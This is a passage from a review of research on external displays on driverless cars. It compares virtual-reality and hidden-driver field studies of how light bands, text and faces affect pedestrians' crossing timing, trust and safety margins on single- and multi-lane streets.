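The 2024 experiment by Devi Subramanian and colleagues suggests that children are not the pedestrians who rely most on the display when deciding whether to cross. A dome light on the driverless car changed from red to green when the car was yielding. One group saw the change early, another saw it late, and a control group had no display.

Adults who saw the early signal crossed sooner than adults who saw none, whether the car braked gently or hard. Children behaved much the same with the early signal as with no display, starting to cross before the car had stopped. The early signal therefore does not explain how soon children stepped out in front of a gently braking car. They seem to have taken the gentle braking itself as a sign that they could cross.

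With the late signal, children crossed later than the control group, whichever way the car braked, apparently because they waited for the green light. Devi Subramanian and colleagues consider this safer. They see the early signal as a possible risk because it encourages people to start crossing while the car is still moving.

That is an argument for a late onset, but the Leeds results give it little support. The late signal did not protect anyone at the first failure, and at the second only people used to the late signal walked out. The children's experiment did not test false signals, because the light turned green only for cars that were yielding. It shows that children will wait for a signal, but not how a child who has learned to wait for the green light responds to a false one.

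### If failures are rare

A defender of displays could object that the Leeds failures were artificial, because the band gave a false signal two of the 26 times it lit up, and no manufacturer would put a car on the road that signals wrongly 8% of the time. If a display gave a false signal to one pedestrian in 100,000, and a third of them stepped out as they did in Leeds, three or four people per million signals would walk in front of a car that was not stopping. Neither Leeds experiment weighed that risk against the benefits of correct signals, and a simulator can't show how often real displays will be wrong.

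The defender can also point out that the car in the 2020 experiment kept going at 48 km/h whatever was in front of it. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from that speed, and most of those who walked out did so when it was much further away than that. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expect emergency braking to soften the consequences, depending on how early the car detects the pedestrian and predicts what they will do. On this argument, a misleading signal leads to a collision only if the car also fails to notice the pedestrian. That is plausible, because a car that lights its display for one person may not have seen another next to them.

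The rarity of misleading signals also creates a risk. Participants in the headset experiment met a misleading approach early and often, and grew warier. Someone who has seen ten thousand correct signals has not had that experience, and has more reason to trust the next one than anyone in a simulator. Better engineering would not make the red-light case rare, because a car with a working display will slow for queues, junctions and other people many times a day, and someone at the kerb may think each of those signals is meant for them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a display's signal may be meant for someone else.

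An earlier German experiment gives the most reassuring evidence on the effect of a single display error. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people in headsets decide 12 times whether to step out in front of a car approaching at 30 km/h. A green walking figure on the car meant it would yield, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong once, on the ninth trial. None of the nine crossed on that trial, even when the car stopped while showing the hand. Their trust, confidence and perceived safety dropped sharply but recovered on the next trial.

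This does not contradict the Leeds result, because few people were at risk. The wrong display alternated between a green figure on a car that did not stop and a yellow hand on one that did, so only four or five people faced the dangerous version. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, the chance that none of them would is still between 11% and 17%. The slower car, which took 4.7 seconds to cover the 39 metres from where it appeared, also gave them longer to notice that it wasn't braking. The experiment does show that one error can leave little impression, since seven of the nine people who had seen the wrong signal said afterwards that the car had behaved as they expected. Holländer and colleagues take the quick recovery as a possible sign of overtrust.

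Later work supports a quick recovery, with some qualifications. In Leeds, trust rose as soon as the failure was over, but not to its earlier level. In the early-signal group it was 6.9 in the fourth block, down from 8.1, and people entered the road later than before. They still trusted a car with a lit band more than one without, which they rated at 5.7. In the videos shown by Eisele and colleagues, people soon went back to crossing as they had before the car failed to yield, but their trust took longer to return. Drivers seem to be similar. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people in a driving simulator used a car that drove itself under certain conditions, and their trust dropped after a failure and then recovered fully.

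The recovery is reassuring for those who fear that one mistake will turn the public against displays, but less so if the same mistake can happen again. According to Kaleefathullah, the five people in the late-signal group who were on the road at the second failure had all been on the road at the first, 13 cars earlier.

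## Virtual streets with several vehicles or lanes

In the Leeds experiments, the car that hit people was the one whose signal had misled them. On a street with more than one lane, a pedestrian who acts on a car's signal can walk into the path of another vehicle even if the first car stops as signaled.

If the 5.85-metre-wide street described earlier has a car in each lane, the near car may stop and display "I am yielding" while the far car approaches at 50 km/h without slowing down. A pedestrian walking at 1.31 metres per second reaches the middle of the street after 2.2 seconds and the far kerb after 4.5. If the far car is 45 metres away when the pedestrian sets off, it is 14 metres from the crossing, or one second away, when they reach the middle. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves no time to react. At that speed, any car between 31 and 62 metres away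 when the pedestrian leaves the kerb would reach the crossing while they are in its lane.

The first car's message was true, but it applied only to that car's half of the road. A pedestrian who takes it to mean that the whole road is clear may not look the other way before the middle line, where they could still stop. Without a display, the same pedestrian would probably have watched the near car until it had almost stopped, and the second car would have passed in the meantime. The display shortens that wait, as intended, but the wait also protected the pedestrian from the second car. If both lanes run in the same direction, the stopped car may also hide the second one.

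Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2023), in *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, identified seven problems that arise when a street has more than one vehicle or pedestrian. With several pedestrians, the most pressing problem is that it is unclear whom a message is for. With several vehicles, pedestrians may face too many signals at once, or rely on one signal and overlook the rest of the traffic.

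### Linking the displays

One remedy is for vehicles to share information so that each display reflects what is happening in both lanes. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a system in virtual reality at the University of Sydney. Thirty-two people wearing headsets walked across a two-way street with lanes 3.5 metres wide and a mixture of automated and human-driven cars. An automated car in the near lane always yielded. In the far lane, an automated car yielded, a human-driven car yielded, or no car yielded. Each participant experienced all three situations with no displays, separate displays and linked displays.

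Each separate display gave pedestrians information only about its own car. A cyan light band swept inwards while the car braked, and once the car had stopped, it projected a green zebra crossing onto its own lane. The linked version projected a red crossing while the far lane was unsafe and turned it green once traffic there had also stopped. Only one car projected the crossing, and an animated Wi-Fi symbol was meant to show that the cars were connected.

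| Outcome | No display | Separate displays | Linked displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crossing initiation time | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.2 s |
| Perceived safety compared with no display (5-point scale) | – | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Collisions in 96 trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Collisions when an automated car yielded in the far lane | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Collisions when a human-driven car yielded in the far lane | 0 | 3 | 5 |
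| Collisions when nobody yielded in the far lane | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Both kinds of display made people feel significantly safer, but there was no sign that either reduced collisions. All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. The number was highest with the linked displays, but the differences between conditions were not significant (p = .384), so the experiment does not show that displays made crossing more dangerous.

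The difference in total collisions comes entirely from trials in which a human-driven car was yielding in the far lane. When an automated car yielded there or no car did, the collisions add up to seven with no display, seven with separate displays and seven with linked ones. Tran and colleagues don't explain this, but they mention that some participants crossed quickly, before the red crossing had turned green.

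Judging by interviews after the collisions, most had causes other than the displays. In thirteen collisions, participants misjudged distance or time, partly because of the limits of virtual reality. They took almost four seconds to cross the far lane, which would take 2.7 seconds at an ordinary walking pace, and the gaps between cars were only 2.5 to 6.5 seconds. In ten collisions, participants assumed that the other vehicle, particularly an automated one, would stop or slow down for them. In three, they thought the separate display's green crossing covered the whole street. One of those three had read about linked displays before the experiment and thought the separate ones were linked too. The best evidence for linking is that nobody hit by a car in the linked condition blamed a misread signal.

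Tran and colleagues measured crossing initiation time from the moment the near car began to slow down. The paper's braking figures are inconsistent, but all of them imply that the car stopped within about seven seconds, and the average participant set off several seconds after that. Separate displays shortened crossing initiation time by 2.3 seconds, which was just significant (p = .048). Linked displays shortened it by 0.6 seconds, which was not significant. Separate displays, which ignored the far lane, may therefore have saved more time than linked displays, which took it into account, though the difference between the two was not significant either.

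Part of the delay came from the design. A zebra crossing means people can walk, but red means stop, and participants resolved this contradiction in different ways. One refused to cross even half the road, while another crossed because it looked like a zebra crossing. Many of those who had not read about the system did not know what the Wi-Fi symbol meant. When nobody yielded in the far lane, the researchers kept the crossing red even during gaps long enough to cross, to see how people treat an overcautious signal. A better design might reduce the delay, but any display that waits for the far lane to clear will still delay people when only the near lane is safe.

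### Vehicles from both sides

Displays fared better in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026), partly because the researchers measured crossing times only when every relevant vehicle stopped. Forty people at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig wore headsets that placed them at the edge of a virtual shared space, an area without lanes or crossings where drivers and pedestrians have equal priority. An automated vehicle approached from each side at 20 km/h, with two human-driven cars behind it. Either both automated vehicles yielded, only one did, or neither did.

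The vehicles had no display, a cyan light band that pulsed when they yielded, augmented reality graphics, or both the band and the graphics. Augmented reality adds graphics to what a person sees through special glasses, and the researchers simulated this inside the headset. The graphics showed the vehicle's planned path on the ground. When the vehicle began to brake, the path shortened and a white line marked where it would stop. Only the wearer sees these graphics, so they are not an external display in the usual sense, but they are a useful comparison. Participants saw videos and heard explanations of all the displays beforehand.

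| Outcome | No display | Light band | Augmented reality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing initiation time, both vehicles yield | 13.9 s | 12.7 s | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Perceived safety (1 to 7), both vehicles yield | 4.40 | 5.25 | 6.05 | 6.48 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 7), neither vehicle yields | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.48 | 5.75 |

These times run from the start of the trial, so they include several seconds before any vehicle braked. The yielding vehicles started 60 metres away and began to brake at 20 metres, after 7.2 seconds. They braked gently, at 1 m/s², and stopped at about 12.8 seconds. Without a display, the average participant set off about a second after both vehicles had stopped. With the light band they set off as the vehicles stopped, and with augmented reality a little over a second earlier, when the vehicles were moving at less than 5 km/h and had under a metre to go. The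 effect is large by the usual measure (partial eta squared = .60). In practice, the displays saved people the final check that the vehicles had stopped, which is useful and carries little risk when both vehicles yield.

The dangerous case in the worked example is when one vehicle yields and the other does not. Half the trials were of this kind, but Wilbrink and Oehl did not analyse crossing times for them, because participants had to let the non-yielding vehicle pass first. They report no safety margins either. Participants felt safer with displays in these trials too, and the gain did not depend significantly on which vehicles yielded. However, the light band reduced reported mental effort only when both vehicles yielded, whereas augmented reality reduced it in every situation. A pulsing band shows that a vehicle is yielding, but the pedestrian still has to work out what the other one is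 doing. Augmented reality leaves less to work out because it draws a line on the ground for each vehicle.

Wilbrink and Oehl also excluded two people who started to cross before the vehicles began to brake. The exclusion is reasonable, because nobody can measure a reaction to a display that has not yet changed, but it removes the participants most inclined to take risks.

### When the lanes disagree

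In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of automated cars, and where they looked. The participants wore headsets and crossed using a controller. The cars came from the left at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and in each trial those in one lane yielded while those in the other kept going. The cars in each lane had no display, a text describing what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or a text telling the pedestrian what to do ("Walk" or "Stop").

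The safety margin in the next table is the time between the pedestrian leaving the point where the paths cross and a car reaching it. Ye and colleagues treat a margin below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

| Near-lane cars | Far-lane cars | Average wait before crossing | Average safety margin, near lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | No display | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Describes car | No display | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |
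| Instructs pedestrian | No display | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| No display | Describes car | 9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| No display | Instructs pedestrian | 9.1 s | 2.0 s |
| Describes car | Describes car | 15.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Instructs pedestrian | Instructs pedestrian | 13.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Describes car | Instructs pedestrian | 14.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Instructs pedestrian | Describes car | 13.4 s | 1.4 s |

When only one lane had displays, people set off two to four seconds sooner than without any, a gain also seen in experiments with a single vehicle. When both lanes had displays, people waited two to three seconds longer than with none. They also reported more mental effort, although displays in one lane had reduced it.

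Ye and colleagues attribute the longer wait to the effort of combining several sources of information. But displays on several vehicles may slow people down only when the messages conflict. In their study, the lanes always behaved differently, so two sets of displays always gave conflicting messages, such as "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the other. In Braunschweig, where both vehicles signalled that they were yielding, people set off sooner. To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues would have needed trials in which both lanes yielded.

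The safety margins are more worrying than the waits. Every combination of displays left people with less time to spare in the near lane than having no display. A shorter margin is understandable when people start sooner, but with displays in both lanes they waited longer and still crossed closer to the cars.

### What people looked at

Displays on far-lane cars drew participants' gaze away from the near lane. Before stepping out, participants spent 17% of their looking time on far-lane cars when no car had a display. When only far-lane cars had displays, that share rose to 27% with instructions and 34% with descriptions. It was almost unchanged, at 18% to 19%, when only near-lane cars had displays.

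Ye and colleagues call this distraction, but the pedestrian in the worked example should have looked at the far lane. People who spent a larger share of their time looking at far-lane cars had a larger number of serious conflicts in the near lane, which they had to cross first. People who paid more attention to the far-lane displays had fewer serious conflicts in the far lane. These correlations do not show that looking caused either result, but they fit the idea that pedestrians need to look at the far lane before they enter it, and that a display there attracts their attention before they have dealt with the near lane.

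Ye and colleagues also counted how often a display in the yielding lane misled people about the other lane. They classed participants as misled when they spent less time than a threshold both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them. They took the threshold from trials without a display in the yielding lane. Participants could be misled in this sense without being hit.

The worked example corresponds to a near-lane car that yields with a display and a far-lane car that keeps going without one. When the near-lane car showed "Walk", 19 of 45 people met the criterion, compared with 7 when it showed "Braking". The difference was wider when the far-lane car yielded and the near-lane car kept going without a display. In that case, "Walk" misled 24 people about the near-lane car and "Braking" misled 5. These figures support the advice against instructions, since "Walk" reads as permission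 to cross the whole road, while "Braking" describes one car. However, participants preferred instructions, which also produced the shortest waits when only the near lane had displays.

Ye and colleagues argue that a display on the non-yielding car helps correct the mistake, but their counts are mixed. When the far-lane cars also had displays, the number of people misled by a near-lane "Walk" fell from 19 to 2, but the number misled by a near-lane "Braking" rose from 7 to 13 or 14. When the yielding cars were in the far lane and showed "Walk", a near-lane "Driving" cut the number misled to 4, but a near-lane "Stop" left it at 21. No single rule about which text to use explains all these results, and the counts may not hold up in another sample because they come from 45 people and depend on a threshold.

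Most of the participants worked or studied in transport, and the cars moved only a little faster than a bicycle. Among these well-informed participants, those who trusted displays more had serious conflicts in the near lane more often, and those who understood displays better had them less often. This result fits Kaleefathullah and colleagues' advice to teach pedestrians what a signal does and does not cover, but the participant in Sydney who mistook separate displays for linked ones shows that teaching can also mislead.

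### Drivers, cyclists and other pedestrians

Everyone near a vehicle can see its display, including people in other cars and on bicycles. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) asked whether one design could serve them all. Forty people took part at Ulm University, each wearing a headset in three roles: a pedestrian, a driver with a steering wheel and pedals, and a cyclist on a stationary bicycle. A cyan light band ran around all four sides of the automated car and blinked when the car yielded. Some scenes added bystanders, and others added a cyclist or pedestrian who crossed the participant's path.

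Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to +3, averaged 1.62 with the light band and 0.64 without it (partial eta squared = .55). The gain did not differ significantly between pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, and the distractions did not significantly change it. Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for everyone. But every automated car participants encountered yielded to them, so the experiment did not test how the three groups would react to a car that signalled for somebody else.

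With the band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later. Pedestrians did not step out significantly sooner. The cyclist crossing their path delayed them by about four seconds.

Two features of the pedestrian scene probably explain why the band did not speed people up. The far lane carried only human-driven cars, none of which stopped, so even pedestrians who fully trusted the near car had to find a gap there. The band may also have come on too late. The car that yielded was the first automated one to arrive after 18 seconds, but in scenes without a crossing cyclist, the average participant entered the street after about 14 seconds. If both times were measured from the start of the scene, many people had already found a gap before the band blinked. Participants complained that the signals came late, and Colley and colleagues recommend starting them three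 to five seconds before the car arrives.

They present the experiment as a test of whether people understand the light without an explanation. However, before each scene with a display, participants read that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. The gain in perceived safety was therefore measured with a signal that people already understood, like the light band in the first Leeds experiment.

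In 2022, the same group at Ulm tested whether other pedestrians influence when people cross, using 18 participants in headsets. External displays again raised perceived safety and trust, but participants' behavior also depended on what other pedestrians did. If people follow those around them, one person who misreads a display could lead others into the road. The experiment also tested time pressure and repeated exposure, but with so few participants it could have detected only large effects of either.

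### Streets where only some cars have displays

For many years, cars with displays would share the road with cars that have none. Pedestrians used to displays may cross earlier and feel safer in front of cars that have them, and become more cautious around cars that don't.

That caution would be sensible if a missing display made people check a vehicle's speed and distance more carefully. Tran and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahadevan and colleagues in which 11 of 12 participants said the absence of displays made them more vigilant. In the same experiment, some people who had seen a positive signal failed to notice a distracted driver in the next lane. People have to look at a car without a display to be wary of it, and the Chinese results suggest that an instruction on another car makes some of them look less.

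Mixed traffic also complicates comparisons between cars with and without displays. If people hesitate more in front of an ordinary car because they have just seen others that signal, part of the measured benefit of displays comes from that added hesitation. An experiment that shows each participant both kinds of car in random order can't separate this hesitation from the benefit of the displays themselves unless another group sees no displays.

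### Which gains survive

The most consistent effect of displays was on perceived safety, which rose in every one of these experiments that measured it with and without displays, whether or not the other vehicles stopped. Perceived safety is therefore a poor guide to actual safety on streets with several vehicles. People in Sydney felt safer with displays, but cars hit them no less often, and a questionnaire about how safe the crossing felt would not have detected the smaller margins that Ye and colleagues measured.

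Displays let people start crossing sooner, and safely, when every relevant vehicle was yielding, as in Braunschweig. People also started sooner when displays covered only one lane, but they crossed with smaller safety margins or were wrongly confident about the rest of the road. When displays reflected both lanes, either because they were linked or because separate cars showed conflicting messages, most or all of the time saving disappeared. The several seconds that a display can save in front of a single car are therefore an upper limit for a two-lane street, and pedestrians can use them safely only when the far lane is clear or its traffic is also stopping.

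## Field trials from Clamann's study of 2017 to the Nottingham road study

Displays usually changed when people crossed virtual streets, but trials with real vehicles gave weaker results. In one of the earliest, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings of Duke University (2017) put a forward-facing display on a van and presented the van to 50 participants as automated, although a person was driving. The display either instructed pedestrians with a "walk" or "don't walk" symbol, or showed the van's speed and left the decision to them. Neither version made a significant difference to how long participants took to decide to cross, compared with no display.

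In *Did It See Me?*, a talk about the experiment, Clamann (2017) reported what participants said afterwards. While 76% had seen the display, only 12% (six people) had used it to decide. Asked for the main information behind their decision, 56% named the van's distance, 46% its speed, 24% the amount of traffic and 4% the display. Yet 46% said that using a display makes the decision easier.

Clamann, Aubert and Cummings attribute the result to pedestrians' established habit of judging whether the gap in front of a vehicle is long enough, which outweighs anything the vehicle displays. Pedestrians make this judgement while the vehicle is still some way off, so a display can change it only if they can read it by then. According to Clamann's talk, guidelines for reading at 30 metres call for letters 15 centimetres tall, which makes "Safe to Cross" about 1.2 metres wide, and a moving display would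 need to be larger. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, and pedestrians usually refuse gaps shorter than three seconds, so someone who goes by the gap has already decided by the time words of that size become readable.

This explanation fits the interviews, but the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the displays had no effect. If the six people who used the display had each decided one second sooner, the average would have fallen by only 0.12 seconds.

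### Recruited participants in Delft and Gothenburg

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), tested a simpler message, the words "self-driving" on a car. Twenty-four people aged 19 to 30 stood beside a closed road at Delft University of Technology while a Toyota Prius drove towards them. One researcher sat behind the wheel, but the passenger drove the car with a joystick. In some approaches the car had the words on its roof, or on its bonnet and door, and the supposed driver ignored the pedestrian. In others it had no sign, and the supposed driver either read a newspaper or looked at the pedestrian as an ordinary driver would.

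Participants could not step onto the road, so they took one step forward at the first moment they would have crossed and one step back at the last moment they would have. The step back marked their critical gap, the smallest gap they would still have used. On average they stepped back when the car was 23 to 25 metres away, and this average differed by less than two metres across the four joystick versions. Neither the signs nor the newspaper changed the gap significantly. Participants reported low stress, between 2.3 and 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 10.

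The team also included an ordinary, hand-driven approach, but the car went faster without the joystick, which shortened the gaps in seconds. The fair comparison is therefore with the joystick-driven car whose supposed driver was paying attention. In almost every approach, participants stepped back before the car began its final slowing, so its stop could not have influenced them, which is further evidence that people decide based on the gap.

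The trial provides less evidence about displays that announce yielding, because the words "self-driving" describe the car's status and don't indicate whether it will stop. Nine of the 20 participants who gave a usable answer also saw through the deception and thought a person had been driving throughout.

The average gap may also hide effects that cancelled each other out. Of the fourteen people who said the signs had influenced them, seven felt less safe or became more careful, while three assumed that the car would stop. Six people said they stepped back earlier because of the newspaper, but one let the car come closer, believing that a self-driving car would always yield.

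People in Gothenburg felt less safe in front of an apparently automated car, and a display removed the difference. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, used the windscreen light band whose lamps spread outwards when the car is about to yield. Their Volvo was right-hand drive, with its real steering wheel concealed and a dummy wheel on the left, where Swedish pedestrians expect the driver. The person at the dummy wheel looked at pedestrians to simulate manual driving and read a newspaper to simulate automated driving, and all the participants believed the deception.

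In a first experiment, nine people imagined themselves at a zebra crossing and said whether they would cross before the car had stopped. The car approached at about 12 km/h. When it was 45 metres away, its light signalled that it would yield, seven or eight seconds before it began to brake. One person said they would have crossed before the car stopped without the display, and three said so with it, a difference too small to rely on.

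The second experiment took place in a parking garage, where 24 people walked across the roadway to a parking meter and back and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. When the car was approaching, the median rating was 5 for the ordinary car, 3 for the automated car without a display and 5 for the automated car with one. When the car was standing still, the medians were 5, 4 and 5. The display made no significant difference when the car drove past before the pedestrian reached the roadway. Several people said they gave lower ratings because they had no contact with a driver.

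These ratings come from people who had just learned what the lights meant. Before the eight test encounters, participants went through nine others, during which the researchers explained and demonstrated the signals. Most had noticed the lights before the explanation, but few had connected them with what the car was going to do. The explanation may also have suggested which answers the researchers hoped for. Because 5 was the top of the scale, the ratings could not have shown whether the display was better than an attentive driver.

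The same newspaper left stress and the gaps people accepted unchanged in Delft but lowered perceived safety in Gothenburg. Distance may explain part of this. People in Delft decided when the car was more than 20 metres away, where they could hardly see the driver's eyes. The car in the garage began to brake about 10 metres from the crossing point and stopped three metres short of it. According to de Winter and Dodou, eye contact helps pedestrians most in this situation. The measures also differed, and a person can feel uneasy about a car without changing when they cross.

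### Passers-by

Recruited participants, unlike most passers-by, know that researchers are watching how they cross. In the 2016 trial by Rothenbücher and colleagues, the driver was disguised as a car seat and the car had no display. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver. They still managed the encounters smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The trial shows that people can cross in front of a car that appears driverless and has no display, as long as it moves as they expect.

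Pedestrians can manage smoothly without behaving exactly as usual. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a Dutch trial with a hidden driver and 130 pedestrians, in which people changed their behaviour when they met the car.

Hensch and colleagues tested a roof-mounted display on a car in a Chemnitz car park. They published the trial in 2020, though Rouchitsas and Alm had already covered it in their 2019 review. The display showed a steady turquoise bar for automated driving, a flashing bar when the car was approaching and a sweeping bar when it was yielding. The car appeared either automated or manually driven, and the researchers interviewed passers-by straight after they met it. Most felt safer with the manually driven car, whether or not the automated one used its display. They did not understand the signals intuitively and only partly trusted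 them, although most thought such displays useful in principle.

Hensch's team and Habibovic's both used abstract light on a slow car in a parking area, but got opposite results for perceived safety. The clearest difference is that Habibovic's participants, in Gothenburg, had the signals explained to them. This fits the Leeds finding that a signal affects people only once they know what it means. The teams also used different lights and recruited people differently, so the comparison can't show whether the explanation caused the different results.

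*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, held on the University of Nottingham campus. The researchers hid the driver of a Nissan Leaf in a seat costume. A second researcher sat in the back, in plain view like a robotaxi passenger, and switched the displays by hand. The car drove a circuit with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing place, and it gave way to everyone.

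The team compared three displays with no display. The first showed a face on a bonnet panel, with eyes that scanned the road and stopped on the pedestrian's side. The face then smiled, and a speech bubble read "I'm giving way". The second, also on a panel, showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The third was a strip of lamps above the windscreen, on which a single "eye" moved from side to side, narrowed and blinked. The yielding message came on as the car began to brake.

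Cameras in the car recorded 520 pedestrians at the four crossing places. Researchers along the route also asked people who had encountered the car to fill in a questionnaire, and 64 did. Of these, 33 believed the car was driving itself and 20 were not sure.

| Display | Pedestrians filmed | Average glance time | Made a hand gesture | Confident they had understood the message | Trusted the message |
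|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1.9 s | 9% | – | – |
| Moving eye | 74 | 1.9 s | 22% | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Car picture and text | 71 | 2.3 s | 18% | 16 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Face and text | 276 | 2.9 s | 9% | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

As in Chemnitz, people had trouble understanding abstract light signals. Fifteen of the 18 respondents who had seen the moving eye found it unclear, while most of those who had seen words understood them without training. Text had the same advantage in the 2019 headset experiment.

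Large and colleagues measured how long people took to walk across, rather than crossing initiation time. The average was 7.6 seconds without a display, 8.0 with the car picture and 8.5 with the face. They attribute the slower crossings to curiosity, since some people paused to take photographs. Crowding is another possible reason, because nearly four times as many people crossed in front of the face as in front of the car picture in the same amount of filming time.

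Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before deciding, and only 10 said it had influenced them. All ten had seen one of the two designs with a panel on the bonnet. Clamann's participants had mostly noticed their display and ignored it, whereas more than half of the Nottingham respondents who noticed theirs in time said they had used it. This suggests that a conspicuous, plainly worded display can influence pedestrians who see it early enough. But the researchers looked for respondents who had reacted visibly to the car, so the share of all pedestrians who noticed the display may be lower.

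Sixty-three of the 520 pedestrians gestured towards the car, 47 of them apparently in thanks. Some may have believed that someone was driving. Almost everyone crossed in front of the car, with or without a display, but this is weak evidence of trust, because three of the four places were marked crossings and pedestrians would have had to leave the crossing to walk behind the car.

### Does vehicle motion already tell pedestrians enough?

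In the three trials that asked how people decided whether to cross, participants said they relied much more on the car's speed and distance than on anything displayed on its exterior.

| Trial | Distance | Speed | Display or sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamann and colleagues, 2017 | 56% | 46% | 4% |
| Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, 2018 | 28% | 33% | 12% |
| Large and colleagues, 2025 | 29% | 40% | 16% |

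The rows are not directly comparable. Clamann's participants could name several factors, while the Nottingham figures include only the most important one. The Delft figures are shares of all the factors people mentioned, with signs counted only for approaches where the car had one.

Sceptics conclude that pedestrians don't need displays. De Winter and Dodou cite Moore and colleagues (2019), who found that pedestrians hardly adjusted their walking even when nobody was in the driver's seat. If that is right, pedestrians lose very little when the driver is removed, so there is little for a display to replace.

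Displays may also do harm by competing for attention. In a 2018 study in real traffic, Shutko and colleagues found that pedestrians glanced at a car no more often when it had a display, but the Nottingham face held people's gaze for a second longer than a car with no display. Both results are open to objection, since a display that attracts no attention is useless and one that attracts too much may distract people from the rest of the road.

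The field trials show that pedestrians can cross without displays, but they provide weaker evidence on whether displays would help. They barely tested early notice of a stop, the benefit that de Winter and Dodou put first. The Nottingham displays changed only when the car began to brake, and the Delft signs never changed. Only the nine-person experiment in Gothenburg gave people several seconds' notice, and it was far too small to measure a benefit. For evidence on early signals, de Winter and Dodou rely on the 2019 headset experiment.

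People's accounts of their own decisions are also weak evidence for either side. In Delft, most of those who noticed the signs said the signs had influenced them, but the average gap did not change. Clamann's participants may likewise have underestimated the influence of a display that they saw and believed they had ignored.

Supporters also argue that people ignored the displays because they were new. De Winter and Dodou cite a test by Cefkin and colleagues (2019) of a light strip on a busy city street. Those interviewed had not noticed it, but most liked the idea and said they would pay more attention once they were used to it. They were only predicting their own behavior, and longer trials are rare. Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. The 197 staff members they questioned reported good experiences more often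 than bad ones, with averages of 3.35 and 1.99 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). People who see a display regularly may therefore come to like it, but these figures do not show that they cross any differently.

Pedestrians do say they want displays. After meeting an automated shuttle that signalled its intentions, 17 of 30 people told Forke and colleagues (2021) that such communication was necessary, and another eight called it helpful. When the Nottingham team asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, 25 of 35 answers named a gesture, light, sound, text or eye contact, although the most common answer was the vehicle's speed or behaviour. The gap between the 46% and the 12% in Clamann's trial shows that people can want a signal without needing one. Still, a company that wants people to accept its cars has reason to care about the 46%.

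Another reply to the sceptics is that vehicle motion is a less reliable guide than they assume. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 crashes at intersections involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them. These crashes show that motion can mislead, but not that a display would have prevented them. De Winter and Dodou name better detection by the car as another remedy.

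Making the car's movement more expressive may not be enough either. Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. The effect was small, and few people understood the movement. Rothenbücher's car caused trouble with a simpler movement, rolling into the crosswalk. Habibovic's light band had a signal for that moment, but the two teams' trials can't show whether it would have helped.

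The disagreement over eye contact is partly about where the encounter happens. De Winter and Dodou cite a car park study by Uttley and colleagues (2020), in which pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Clamann's and Rodríguez Palmeiro's participants faced a vehicle approaching along a road, where they could judge the gap. In a car park, vehicles are slow and close, and it is often unclear who should go first. The sceptics' case is strongest for roads, while the Gothenburg ratings suggest that a display people understand can reassure them in a garage.

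De Winter and Dodou also see a use for status messages showing that a car is automated, which would stop people from mistaking someone reading at the wheel for a careless driver. The Delft signs carried such a message, and they made some people warier and others more confident. Knowing that a car is automated seems to help only if people agree on what automated cars do.

In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues find that researchers broadly agree on simple visual cues that make a car's intent clear, but still disagree about whether displays are necessary. Companies also differ. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that mark automated driving, while most automated vehicles known to be operating in China have no dedicated display.

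None of the field trials described here deliberately varied the car's braking, and Large and colleagues did not record it. The trials therefore can't show how much a display adds when braking is easy to read compared with when it is not. That comparison requires hidden-driver trials that combine light bands with different braking.

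## Hidden-driver trials that combined light bands with different braking

In a 2020 trial, Faas and colleagues varied the messages a light band showed pedestrians but kept the vehicle's braking the same. Their 59 participants encountered a vehicle that seemed to have no driver, some at an intersection without traffic lights and the others in a parking lot. Each person saw it with no display and with four versions of the band. One version showed only the status message, "I am driving automatically", and the others added the detection message, the intent message or both.

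In *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the vehicle at the intersection came from the participant's left at 30 km/h, began to brake 25 metres away and stopped 7 metres away. If it slowed evenly, it took 4.3 seconds to stop.

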